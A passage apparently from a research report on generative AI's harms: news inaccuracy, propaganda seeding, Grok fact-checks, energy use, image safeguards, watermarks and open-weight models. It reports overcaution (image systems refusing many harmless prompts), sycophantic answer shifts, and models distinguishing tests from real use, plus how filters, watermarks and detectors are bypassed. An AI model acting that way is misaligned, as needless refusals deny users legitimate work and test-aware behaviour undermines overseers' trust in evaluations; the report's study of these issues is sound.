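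### Wrong answers about the news

A chatbot can mislead people without being instructed to persuade anyone. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions in 14 languages about current affairs. Journalists then assessed the answers for accuracy, sourcing and context, and for whether they separated opinion from fact.

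EBU (2025) found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI assistants' answers it evaluated. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing.

The 20% figure is the best guide to how often a user would form a false belief. An answer with a missing or wrong source can still be correct, but the reader cannot easily check it. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC also lists invented links, over-confident wording, refusals to answer legitimate questions, and answers that change with the question's wording, sometimes because of sycophancy.

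The BBC ran a similar study earlier in 2025. The BBC's own results improved between the two rounds but still showed high levels of error. Developers have replaced the assistants since then, so the percentages may no longer hold, but the number of people exposed has probably grown. The EBU cites a 2025 survey in which 7% of people who follow news online, and 15% of those under 25, used AI assistants to get it.

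### Propaganda written for chatbots

An assistant that searches the web bases its answers on the pages it finds. If reliable outlets have written little about a subject, a propagandist can supply most of those pages and influence the assistant's answers, even if no human readers visit the pages themselves.

The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state propaganda in many languages and have few human readers. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, found disinformation in only 5% of the answers from four chatbots and references to Pravda sites in 8%.

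The questions probably explain much of the difference. NewsGuard used leading and hostile questions as well as innocent ones, and tested only claims it knew the network had spread. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited Pravda mainly on narrow subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. They attribute this to gaps in the available information and doubt that the network has manipulated the models. The risk therefore seems low for an ordinary question about a major event, and higher for an obscure rumour, which readers have fewer other ways to check.

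Political campaigns now have an interest in the same method. Velez and colleagues note growing concern about generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing web pages so that chatbots will repeat them. They suggest that biased sources could influence people more than the hidden instructions in their experiment did.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Many people on X use a chatbot to check what they read. They can ask Grok "is this true?" about a post and get an answer within seconds. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports that this question was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the site. *@Grok Is This True?*, a study by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, counts 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Other versions of the study give 1.4 to 1.6 million.

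For *Fact-check?* (2026), researchers hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). *Asking Grok* (2026) gives an earlier figure for Grok of about 54%. The similar rates in *Fact-check?* are only limited reassurance, because the fact-checkers often disagreed about what was true. With only 188 posts, the study could also have missed a real gap of several points.

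Grok does worse with footage during a war, when reliable reports are scarce and fakes spread quickly. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes a flood of recycled videos and AI-generated footage of strikes that never happened. Grok gave contradictory answers about whether one such video, of a destroyed airport, was real. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that manipulated content was far greater in volume and reach during the war that began in February 2026 than in earlier conflicts.

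Speed may be part of the problem. A three-month field test on X used a slower method, in which a language model searched the web and X before drafting a note to appear under a misleading post. The test's abstract, reproduced in Human Progress' *LLMs show promising capabilities for fact-checking on social media*, describes such models as promising for this work. Each of Grok's mistakes may also do limited damage, since its answers often reached only small audiences in an analysis of 169,137 exchanges cited in *Fact-check?*.

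### Calling real evidence fake

As fakes improve, genuine recordings become easier to deny. Trump falsely claimed in December 2023 that a montage of his gaffes was AI-generated, and in August 2024 he said the same of a crowd of Harris supporters, according to PolitiFact. Researchers call the benefit of such a denial the liar's dividend.

Fakes of other people make a politician's denial of a genuine video more believable. Suppose that politicians deny every damaging video, real or fake, so a denial is not evidence either way. A viewer with no other information should be 98% confident that a given video is genuine if one in 50 is fake, but only 75% confident if one in four is. Labels on AI-made content help only partly, because a missing label doesn't prove that a recording is real.

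In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested on more than 15,000 Americans whether politicians regain support by falsely dismissing a scandal as misinformation. They regained some when people had only read about the scandal, but generally not when people had seen it on video. The researchers collected their data before video generators became widely available, so people who have since seen many convincing fakes may be more willing to believe the denial.

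## What does general-purpose generation cost the environment?

Even a harmless chatbot answer uses electricity. The amount is very small, but total use is growing quickly, and much of the burden falls on the places where companies build data centres.

### Where the costs arise

The environmental impact begins with making the chips. *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023) cites an estimate that manufacturing accounts for up to half of the carbon footprint of a language model at Meta. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attributes about 30% of the emissions from a typical Gemini text prompt mainly to making the hardware. Manufacturing accounts for a larger share of the total when the same chips run on cleaner electricity.

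Luccioni and colleagues compared the energy used to train and to run BLOOMz-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Training and fine-tuning took about 59,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh), and each request took about 0.0001 kWh. At that rate, about 593 million requests would use as much energy as training and fine-tuning, and a popular chatbot could receive that many within a day. Leading models take far more energy to train, but the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, concludes in *Key questions on energy and AI* that most of AI's energy consumption now comes from use.

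Servers turn electricity into heat, and many data centres evaporate water to remove it. Google's data centres consume 1.15 litres of water for each kWh that the computers use. New data centres can also require new power plants and grid connections, which take years to build.

### General models and specialised ones

Luccioni and colleagues measured the energy use of 88 models across ten tasks. For three of the tasks, they compared specialised models with eight general ones. One specialised model that judged whether reviews were positive or negative emitted 0.32 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per 1,000 requests. Two of the general models emitted 2.66 and 4.67 grams, 8 and 15 times as much. For summaries, specialised models emitted 4 to 10 grams and general ones 20 to 30, a smaller gap that came mostly from the general models' larger size.

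To label a text "positive" or "negative", a specialised model chooses between those two options, whereas a general one has to process instructions explaining the task and then generate the word from its whole vocabulary. The extra energy may have made the general models somewhat more accurate, since they did better on average at classifying text. Training one model for many tasks can also use less energy than training a separate model for each, although heavy use can cancel that saving.

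Zschache and Hartwig (2025) of the German Environment Agency made a similar comparison with newer models in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*. They sorted public comments about where to store nuclear waste into 14 topics. The most accurate method was a simple classifier that used a small pretrained network and 189 labelled examples. It beat all 11 language models, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters.

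Language models were more accurate on some other tasks. Llama 3.1 70B put 88% of news articles in the right category, compared with 83% for the best simple classifier. To sort 200 articles, it used 34.15 watt-hours, about 16,000 times the classifier's 0.0021. The exact ratio is uncertain because the measuring tool is imprecise for very short runs. On restaurant and other reviews with one to five stars, language models beat simple classifiers by more than 8 percentage points, which might justify the extra energy.

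The test favoured the simple classifiers in one respect, because only they received labelled examples. Somebody also has to label those examples, and the energy figures exclude training for both kinds of model. Small language models can also do well when developers train them for one job. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that such models matched or beat leading general-purpose models at identifying relationships between people or things in a text.

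*Small is Sufficient* (2025) estimates that choosing a smaller but adequate model for each task could have cut AI's electricity use by 27.8% in 2025, or 31.9 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kWh each). The possible saving ranged from 1% to 98% depending on the task. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes choosing the model with the highest value of:

performance / (E + λC)

Here E is the energy the model uses over its lifetime, C is its economic cost, and λ is the weight given to that cost. The formula needs a minimum standard of performance, because otherwise a nearly useless model could score best by using almost no energy. The paper's stated aim includes such a standard, expert-level performance in the chosen field.

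These savings are easiest to get in repetitive work, such as sorting thousands of letters a day. Someone who asks a model about a ceiling stain and then asks it to write a letter to the landlord has no obvious specialised alternative. Companies could still send easy requests to smaller models, but the IEA notes that competition and users' expectations encourage them to deploy more capable models than their tasks require.

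### Text, pictures, video and agents

The same product may offer quick answers, pictures, and agents that plan and carry out a task in several steps. These differ enormously in how much energy they use.

| Request | Electricity | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|
| Text answer from a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.05 Wh | IEA, chips only |
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | Elsworth and colleagues, including data-centre overhead |
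| Picture | 2.9 Wh | Luccioni and colleagues, average for older open models |
| Agent task with long reasoning | 50 Wh | IEA, estimate, chips only |

Luccioni and colleagues found that generating an image took about 60 times as much energy as generating text, but each of their text requests produced only ten new tokens. At the same energy per token, a 500-token answer would have used about 2.4 Wh, nearly as much as an image. The image models also differed widely, and the least efficient used 11.5 Wh per image.

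More recently, the IEA estimated that generating a high-resolution picture takes about ten times the energy of a short text request, and generating a video takes hundreds to thousands of times the energy of that request, depending on the video's length and resolution. Text also takes more energy when the model reasons at length, because it generates many tokens that the user never sees.

The IEA's agent estimate assumes four to six calls to the same model that produced the 0.05 Wh text answer, with long reasoning turned on. The IEA calculated it from the number of tokens and did not measure a commercial agent. The estimated 50 Wh is a thousand times the energy of the text answer, but it would run a 100-watt television for only half an hour, and an agent may finish a job that would take a person much longer.

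### A billion prompts a day

Google's median can be scaled up to a billion text prompts a day:

0.24 Wh × 1,000,000,000 = 240 megawatt-hours a day

240 megawatt-hours × 365 ≈ 88 gigawatt-hours a year

According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. The billion prompts would account for about 0.02% of that. Data centres also do much work unrelated to generative AI, such as storing files and running websites.

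Multiplying the median by the number of prompts doesn't give Gemini's total energy use, though. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for the model that handled the middle prompt. They chose this method because a few very demanding prompts would raise an overall average, but the electricity those prompts use is part of the total. If 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one agent task uses 50 Wh, the median is 0.24 Wh but the average is 0.74 Wh, about three times as high.

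The figure includes cooling, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and other overhead. Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 Wh. The figure still leaves out pictures and video, training, outside networks and users' own devices.

Requests use little electricity in total, even with a generous allowance for heavier ones. The IEA calculated that 10 billion requests a day at 1 Wh each would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of data centre consumption. Someone who sends 20 median prompts a day uses about as much electricity as three minutes of television, so giving up text chats would hardly change a household's energy use.

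Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and AI-focused data centres used 50% more, while world electricity demand grew by 3%. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, so data centres used about 1.7% of the total. In April 2026, the IEA expected them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world total. Its newest projection is roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

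### Carbon and water

By Google's figures, a billion median prompts a day would cause about 30 tonnes of emissions and consume 260,000 litres of water. Both numbers depend heavily on what Google counts.

The carbon figure includes a credit for the clean electricity Google buys. With that credit, Google's electricity caused 94 grams of emissions per kWh in 2024, compared with 345 grams based on the grids its data centres used. Using the higher number raises the estimate for a median prompt from 0.03 to about 0.09 grams. Buying clean power can help pay for new wind and solar farms, but a data centre still draws on whatever the local grid is producing at the time.

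The figure of 0.26 millilitres of water per prompt covers only cooling at the data centre, not the water used by power plants and chip factories. The French company Mistral reported 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer, more than 170 times as much. Mistral used a life-cycle assessment, which usually counts more stages of production, so the gap doesn't mean that its data centres use 170 times as much water.

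The IEA projects that emissions from all data centres will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total. That projection includes services other than AI, and actual emissions will depend on how many data centres companies build and what powers them. Technology companies have already contracted for renewable power equal to almost half of data centres' current consumption, but some developers are turning to gas.

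### Efficiency and rebound

Google cut the energy used by its median text prompt 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier. The way they define the median may exaggerate the improvement across the whole service, because the median would fall sharply if Google moved most ordinary prompts to a small model, even if the remaining prompts used as much energy as before.

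*Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (2025) found that better software for running a model could cut the model's energy use by 73% compared with an unoptimised set-up. A company that already uses such software can't make the same saving again. Chips have improved more steadily. According to the IEA, leading AI processors do 30% to 40% more work per unit of energy each year.

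Efficiency also makes AI cheaper, which can lead people to use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when the extra use outweighs the saving. If each request needs a tenth of the energy but people make 20 times as many requests, total consumption doubles. The IEA reports that major providers' active users tripled in a year and their revenue rose fivefold. Lower costs probably explain only part of that growth, because the models also became more useful.

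Energy use can also rise without more requests if people switch to more demanding uses. OpenAI's users make 4 billion pictures a week. If each took ten times the energy of a median Gemini prompt, those pictures would use about 0.5 TWh a year, nearly six times as much as the billion daily text prompts. Agents could add more, since they can keep working when nobody is waiting for an answer. The IEA projects that data centres' consumption will roughly double by 2030, even assuming substantial efficiency gains.

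### Effects on particular places

Data centres cluster where they can get power, fast network connections and tax incentives. The IEA finds that they account for 20% to 30% of electricity demand in some states, cities and regions. It examined 21 very large AI data centres in the United States and found 19 of them within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Once complete, each is likely to use as much electricity as 600,000 to 5 million households.

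Requests for grid connections are growing faster than consumption. In Texas, the queue for large users, mainly data centres, reached more than 230 gigawatts in January 2026, while the state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Many of these projects will never be built, so the queues are a poor forecast of demand, but grid operators still have to study each request and decide which power lines to build. Alberta temporarily capped new connections for data centres after receiving requests that exceeded the province's peak demand.

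Slow grid connections have led some American developers to plan their own gas-fired power plants. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power could serve data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. A reliable supply would require generating capacity 30% to 70% above the data centre's demand, because AI computing causes sudden swings in power use and there is no grid backup.

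A new data centre can raise or lower local electricity prices. If supply is already tight, it may require new power plants and lines, and other customers may have to pay part of the cost. If there is spare capacity, its large, steady demand can spread the fixed costs over more electricity and lower prices.

The effect of water use depends on location, which a global average per prompt doesn't reflect. About 80% of the water Google withdraws evaporates, and this loss matters more in a dry region than a wet one. Google plans to use air cooling in new data centres where water is scarce. This reduces local water demand but can increase electricity use, since Google uses water cooling partly to save energy.

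### Energy that AI could save

AI can also reduce energy use, for example by helping factories run more efficiently. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That equals roughly 3,600 TWh, almost four times the electricity the agency expects data centres to use in 2030. The comparison is rough because the savings include fuels as well as electricity, and the emissions avoided would depend on which fuels people stopped burning.

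The estimate describes what is possible if companies overcome the barriers to adoption. Energy companies told the IEA that the biggest barrier was a lack of digital skills. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that adoption is not keeping pace with AI's demand for power. The IEA also estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which could offset much or all of the saving.

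These savings also don't necessarily justify general-purpose generation. A specialised model can predict when an electrical transformer will fail without being able to write letters or edit photographs.

### What companies do not publish

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt used 0.34 Wh, but he did not explain how the company measured this or what the figure included. Google published its measurement method, but not how many prompts Gemini handles or how much energy goes into training it and generating images and videos. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the total energy use of either product.

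The companies' building plans make this gap more important. A billion median Gemini prompts a day would need an average of 10 megawatts, while the smallest of the 21 American sites has a planned capacity of 600 megawatts. Most of the new capacity must therefore be for other work, such as training, video, agents and business services. The IEA found that no company that publishes per-prompt figures had explained how it would divide its planned capacity among these uses. Without that breakdown, outsiders cannot tell whether smaller language models or fewer generated videos would save more energy.

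## How well do safeguards work?

An image editor can receive the same photograph and the same prompt from people with different purposes. Suppose the photograph shows a woman in a hospital gown, and the prompt asks the editor to show her bare chest with the scar a mastectomy would leave. The woman may have uploaded it herself while preparing for breast cancer surgery. An illustrator may need the picture for a patient leaflet and have her permission. Or a former partner may want to humiliate her by sending it to her colleagues.

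### One request, layer by layer

A provider can first check the user's account, which shows whether the user has paid, what the account has done before, and what age the user has given. The provider can then bar children and repeat offenders. But an age check applies only to the user, not to a woman whose photograph is uploaded, and it can't establish whether she agreed. Requiring payment is also a weak barrier. When X limited Grok's public image tool to paying users, those users could still make the same kinds of pictures.

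An input filter then examines the request. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI has a language model compare the request with its policies before the image generator receives it. A second model checks the text and the uploaded photograph together. These checks can detect the hospital gown and the request for nudity, but they can't show who is asking or what that person will do with the result.

Firms that build on another company's model may have to add their own filter, and a ready-made one can miss some harms. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free filter that covers 13 categories of harm but checks images for only six of them, all involving sex, violence or self-harm. The filter detects hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors only in text.

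To find pictures of child abuse, OpenAI compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known material and uses a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn to look for new material. Only the classifier can catch a newly generated picture, but according to Tech Policy Press, there are fewer than five such classifiers on the market and their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous tests.

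If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it, depending on what it learned to refuse. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained unified models to refuse to draw feet, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The models refused most requests containing the word "feet", but when a request used a rare expression for feet, all but one of them never refused. A developer who doesn't know the expression can't test for it, so the training can look more successful than it is.

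An output filter checks the finished picture, including anything the user didn't ask for. In the mastectomy example, it would detect a bare chest whether the picture was a medical preview or a fake nude. OpenAI ran filters on the frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts of videos from its generator Sora 2, but a transcript can't reveal a cloned voice.

If the provider delivers the picture, the provider can mark it as AI-made. The mark may later help someone find out where the picture came from, but it doesn't stop the former partner from sending it.

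Monitoring continues after a model delivers its output. OpenAI, for example, uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for biological misuse, and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of it. Reviewing an account's whole history can reveal misuse spread across requests that each looked harmless. A woman depicted in a generated image could report that she did not consent, information that every other safeguard lacks. By then, however, she has usually already been harmed, and the provider can't retrieve copies that people have saved.

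Layers of safeguards help most when they make different mistakes. OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0 included 685 rule-breaking images. If the checks on requests and pictures had failed independently, at the rates each failed on its own, about 20 of those images would have passed both. The actual number was 27, a difference small enough to be chance. But OpenAI's own policies covered these images. A forged receipt can look innocent both as a request and as a picture, so it may pass both checks for the same reason.

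### Refusing people who mean no harm

The provider could block all nudity, but that would stop the patient and the illustrator as well as the former partner. A clinic that offered a program only for previewing surgery could check each patient's identity and records. The provider of a general image editor lacks this information about most users, so it has to apply much the same rules to all of them.

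In their editing test of November 2026, Yang and colleagues also measured how often systems refused harmless edits. The safe pictures in that test came from categories such as violence and so had risky themes. The researchers therefore also tried two of the systems on 200 ordinary photographs. The refusal rates for risky themes are averages over neutral instructions and instructions to hide sensitive content.

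| System | Harmful edits blocked | Harmless edits blocked, risky themes | Harmless edits blocked, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 87.1% | 10.9% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini | 81.6% | 7.0% | 0.7% |
| Alibaba's Qwen, hosted by Alibaba | 7.2% | 1.5% | Not tested |
| Alibaba's Qwen, run locally | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

Google's system blocked more harmful edits than OpenAI's, but also more harmless ones. Both were much more likely to refuse a harmless edit when a safe picture had a risky theme. A nurse or a war reporter would therefore get more needless refusals than someone editing holiday photographs.

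Yang and colleagues recorded only whether a system returned a picture, not whether the picture was harmful. OpenAI's model blocked only 68.5% of the harmful instructions when they came with ordinary photographs. That may be a weakness, but the pictures it returned may have been harmless, because an instruction to emphasise unsafe content has little effect on a photograph that contains none.

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is an older test that covers more kinds of request. It tested five image generators on 1,800 harmless prompts that sounded risky and 1,785 harmful ones. It counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the system refused or drew something harmless.

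| System | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 82.5% | 51.7% |
| DALL-E 3 for developers | 67.4% | 18.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62.2% | 35.9% |
| Imagen 3 | 57.5% | 29.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 19.5% | 2.0% |

Safer systems generally refused more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean identical rankings). Much of this seems to depend on the rules around the model, since Cheng and colleagues suspect that the ChatGPT version of DALL-E 3 had the same filters as the developer version but stricter policies. Still, a safer system doesn't have to refuse more harmless prompts. The developer version was safer than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and refused harmless prompts less often.

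In the category of illegal activities, DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused harmless prompts more often (74%) than harmful ones (67%), and so did FLUX1.1 Pro. One harmless prompt for a video game scene about smuggling was refused, while its realistic counterpart got through. As in the editing test, single words may have triggered the refusals.

Cheng and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the harmless prompts in safer terms. For prompts about illegal activities, this lowered ChatGPT's refusal rate from 74% to 3%. However, human raters judged that only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so many users would have received a picture of something other than what they asked for.

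Developers have replaced all of these generators, but needless refusals continue. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in pictures, reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. The rate for prompts about race was 44%, and the refused prompts included neutral ones about Persian people and about women in Bangladesh. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for writing interactive stories, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 misclassified four harmless creative prompts as dangerous cyber content. GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital.

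### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when harmful requests are rare. Suppose an image service receives 100 million requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. If its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, it will miss 5,000 harmful requests and block 999,000 harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
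|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmless requests | 999,000 | 98,901,000 | 99,900,000 |

The filter blocks about 1.09 million requests, of which only 8.7% are harmful. If the provider suspended every account after one blocked request, most of the suspended users would have done nothing wrong. Staff would need about 18,000 hours to review the blocked requests at one minute each. OpenAI's users make 100 million pictures in less than six hours.

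The assumed error rates are realistic. In OpenAI's test of the better Images 2.5 model, the safeguards blocked 21.9% of hostile prompts and let unsafe pictures through for 1.09%, so they stopped about 95% of the unsafe results. The assumed needless refusal rate of 1% lies between the 0.7% and 3.6% that Yang and colleagues found for ordinary photographs. The share of harmful requests is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

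If 1 in 10 requests were harmful, 91% of the requests blocked by the same filter would be harmful. A provider can therefore use strict rules with fewer unfair refusals where abuse is common, such as requests to undress someone in an uploaded photograph. Applying those rules to every picture of a person would bring back the unfair refusals.

Making the filter less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more harm through. A second, more careful check of the blocked requests could work better. If it cleared 95% of the harmless ones and mistakenly released 5% of the harmful ones, about 50,000 harmless requests would stay blocked instead of 999,000, but harmful requests getting through would rise from 5,000 to 9,750. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm, since 4,750 more fake nudes matter much more than the same number of rude cartoons.

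### Signed records and invisible watermarks

Companies mark AI-made pictures in two main ways. The first is a signed record attached to the file, usually following a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The generator's maker records that AI produced the picture and adds a cryptographic signature calculated from the record and the picture. If someone alters either, the signature no longer matches. But the record is separate from the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't include it, and a website can delete it when someone uploads the file.

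The second is an invisible watermark in the pixels. Google's SynthID, which OpenAI also uses, makes changes that people can't notice but a matching detector can read. The mark should survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots, according to Rijo's *Explaining SynthID* (2026).

Many watermarks encode a string of bits (zeros and ones), and the detector has to tolerate some damage to it. Suppose that a watermark has 32 bits and the detector accepts a picture if at least 28 match. In an unmarked picture, each bit matches with a probability of one half, so the probability of a false alarm is:

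(1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 + 35,960) / 2³² ≈ 1 in 104,000

The five numbers count the ways to have zero, one, two, three or four wrong bits. Requiring all 32 bits to match would lower the probability to 1 in 4.3 billion, but a single damaged bit would prevent the watermark from being detected.

In *WARP*, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) tested 32 watermarking methods against 34 kinds of damage and attack. Some methods that withstood ordinary distortions were highly vulnerable when another watermark overwrote them. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites a proof by Zhao and colleagues that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks.

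Ordinary editing can also destroy a watermark. *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (2026) tested five methods that mark only part of a picture, which would be useful when AI has changed one object in a real photograph. The methods failed on small regions, and generative AI edits could break the watermarks even when the editor didn't mean to.

According to *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, Google told the charity that even a watermark that survives can't show whether AI made a whole picture or only modified one. A real photograph brightened with AI could therefore carry the same mark as a fabricated scene, which would help a politician who wanted to dismiss the photograph as fake.

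### Detectors and labels in practice

Google opened its SynthID detector to the public on October 7, 2026. It checks pictures, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, according to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026). A negative result doesn't prove a file was made without AI, as Rijo's *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026) points out, because other companies' tools may leave no such mark.

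Positive results can be wrong too. Two weeks after the launch, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had flagged five pictures shared by politicians for AI generation or editing, although the people who posted them said AI hadn't been used. Google then updated the tool. Using a chatbot to run the check adds another source of error. In January, The Intercept (2026) got contradictory answers from Gemini about the same picture, and Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, described a similar problem with a video in July. In such cases, the watermark could be intact and the chatbot could be misreporting the result.

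Watermarks have also helped. In July, the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in a fake picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The mark gave fact-checkers good evidence, but many people had seen the picture by then.

Most people never use a detector and would rely on a label from the site where they see the picture. In an audit published in October 2025, Indicator posted 516 AI-made pictures and videos on five social platforms, which correctly labelled 169 (33%). In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 items. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 pictures.

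Nobody in these audits was trying to hide that the content was AI-generated. Much of the failure came from companies that did not attach the marks or did not act on them. Meta, for example, did not appear to add C2PA records to pictures from its own AI site. But LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Both audits came before EU rules on machine-readable marks took effect in August 2026, so labelling may have improved since.

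Detectors work poorly when someone tries to deceive them. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors for only six of 13 AI companies and fooled all but one of those detectors. Even a perfect label would leave much of the harm from fake nudes in place, because colleagues of the woman depicted would still see the picture.

### Safeguards on downloaded models

A provider that runs a model on its own servers controls every layer of safeguards, but with an open-weight model, that control passes to whoever downloads it. That user can leave out the filters, which are separate programs, and can change the weights that trained refusals depend on. The developer also has no account to suspend and no record of the requests.

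Alibaba's hosted version of Qwen blocked few harmful edits, and the version that Yang and colleagues ran themselves blocked none. Both used the same underlying model, so the difference came from what Alibaba's servers added.

Developers of open models have tried several defences, including an optional checker that compares each finished picture with a list of unsafe concepts, most of them sexual. Users can remove the checker, but even when Cheng and colleagues turned it on for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, it caught only 16.5% of the pictures generated from harmful sexual prompts and 3% of those from all harmful prompts.

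Other developers change the model's weights. They can fine-tune a generator to forget a concept, though Cheng and colleagues note that such methods usually deal with one problem at a time. Stable Signature, which Abud and colleagues tested, fine-tunes part of a generator so that its images carry a watermark. Users can't simply skip this step as they could a separate watermarking program, but the watermark only helps trace images, and users can still alter the weights.

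Of the safeguards, filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, has the best evidence, but that evidence covers only precise knowledge. It doesn't extend to pictures such as fake nudes, which a generator can make by combining abilities that are harmless on their own.

### Which developers and measures do best

Published tests allow only a rough comparison of developers because they cover different model versions and requests. OpenAI has the strongest evidence for images. GPT-5 produced unsafe output less often than Gemini in UniSAFE, and GPT Image 2 refused far fewer requests than Nano Banana 2 in IMPLICIT-Bench. OpenAI also publishes failure rates for its image products, but the system card for Images 2.5 doesn't report how often the product refuses harmless requests.

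In the test by Yang and colleagues, Google's editing system blocked slightly more harmful instructions than OpenAI's but also refused more requests needlessly. Alibaba's hosted Qwen blocked very little. xAI's record is also poor, judging by Reuters' tests of Grok. The better systems are not safe for every purpose, since even GPT Image 2 refused few of the requests in FVH-Bench.

Evidence from real use is much thinner. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data is still limited on the frequency and severity of harms such as scams and non-consensual intimate imagery. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good test results may not hold after deployment.

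After X placed new limits on Grok, the share of pictures showing people in minimal attire fell sharply in AI Forensics' samples. This is the clearest reduction seen in real use, but public attention and users' interest were changing at the same time, so the limits may not explain the whole drop.

Fingerprint matching helped LAION remove links to abuse images from its dataset, but nobody has measured how many new abuse images this prevented. The McConnell case shows that a watermark can help correct a false story, but not that watermarking leads people to produce or believe fewer fakes.

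A provider could measure a new filter's effect more directly by first introducing it for randomly chosen accounts, then comparing the number of confirmed victim reports linked to accounts with and without it. It would have to count reports from the people in the pictures rather than blocked requests, because fewer blocked requests could mean either that users had stopped trying or that the filter had stopped detecting their attempts.

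## Is the generality of the models to blame?

The provider of a general image editor usually can't tell who is asking for a picture or why, so some harm gets through however good its safeguards are. Some critics therefore treat generality itself as a cause of harm. Pegah Maham and Sabrina Küspert argue much of this case in their brief for Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. They call general-purpose models "inherently dual-use", meaning they can serve both helpful and harmful ends.

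### The case against generality

The case for blaming generality rests on four claims: nobody can list all of a general model's uses in advance, one flaw can affect every product built on the model, useful abilities come with harmful ones, and access is cheap and widespread.

Providers can't test every use of a model if nobody can list them all. To find out how much this matters, researchers could collect the harms reported after a model's release and count how many the provider had tested for. Grok would be weak evidence for blaming generality, because staff had reportedly warned xAI about sexual images. An untested use also isn't necessarily dangerous. A participant in the discussion of *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* argues that a metal rod in a car is just as strong if no safety standard exists for it, although fitting it would be unwise.

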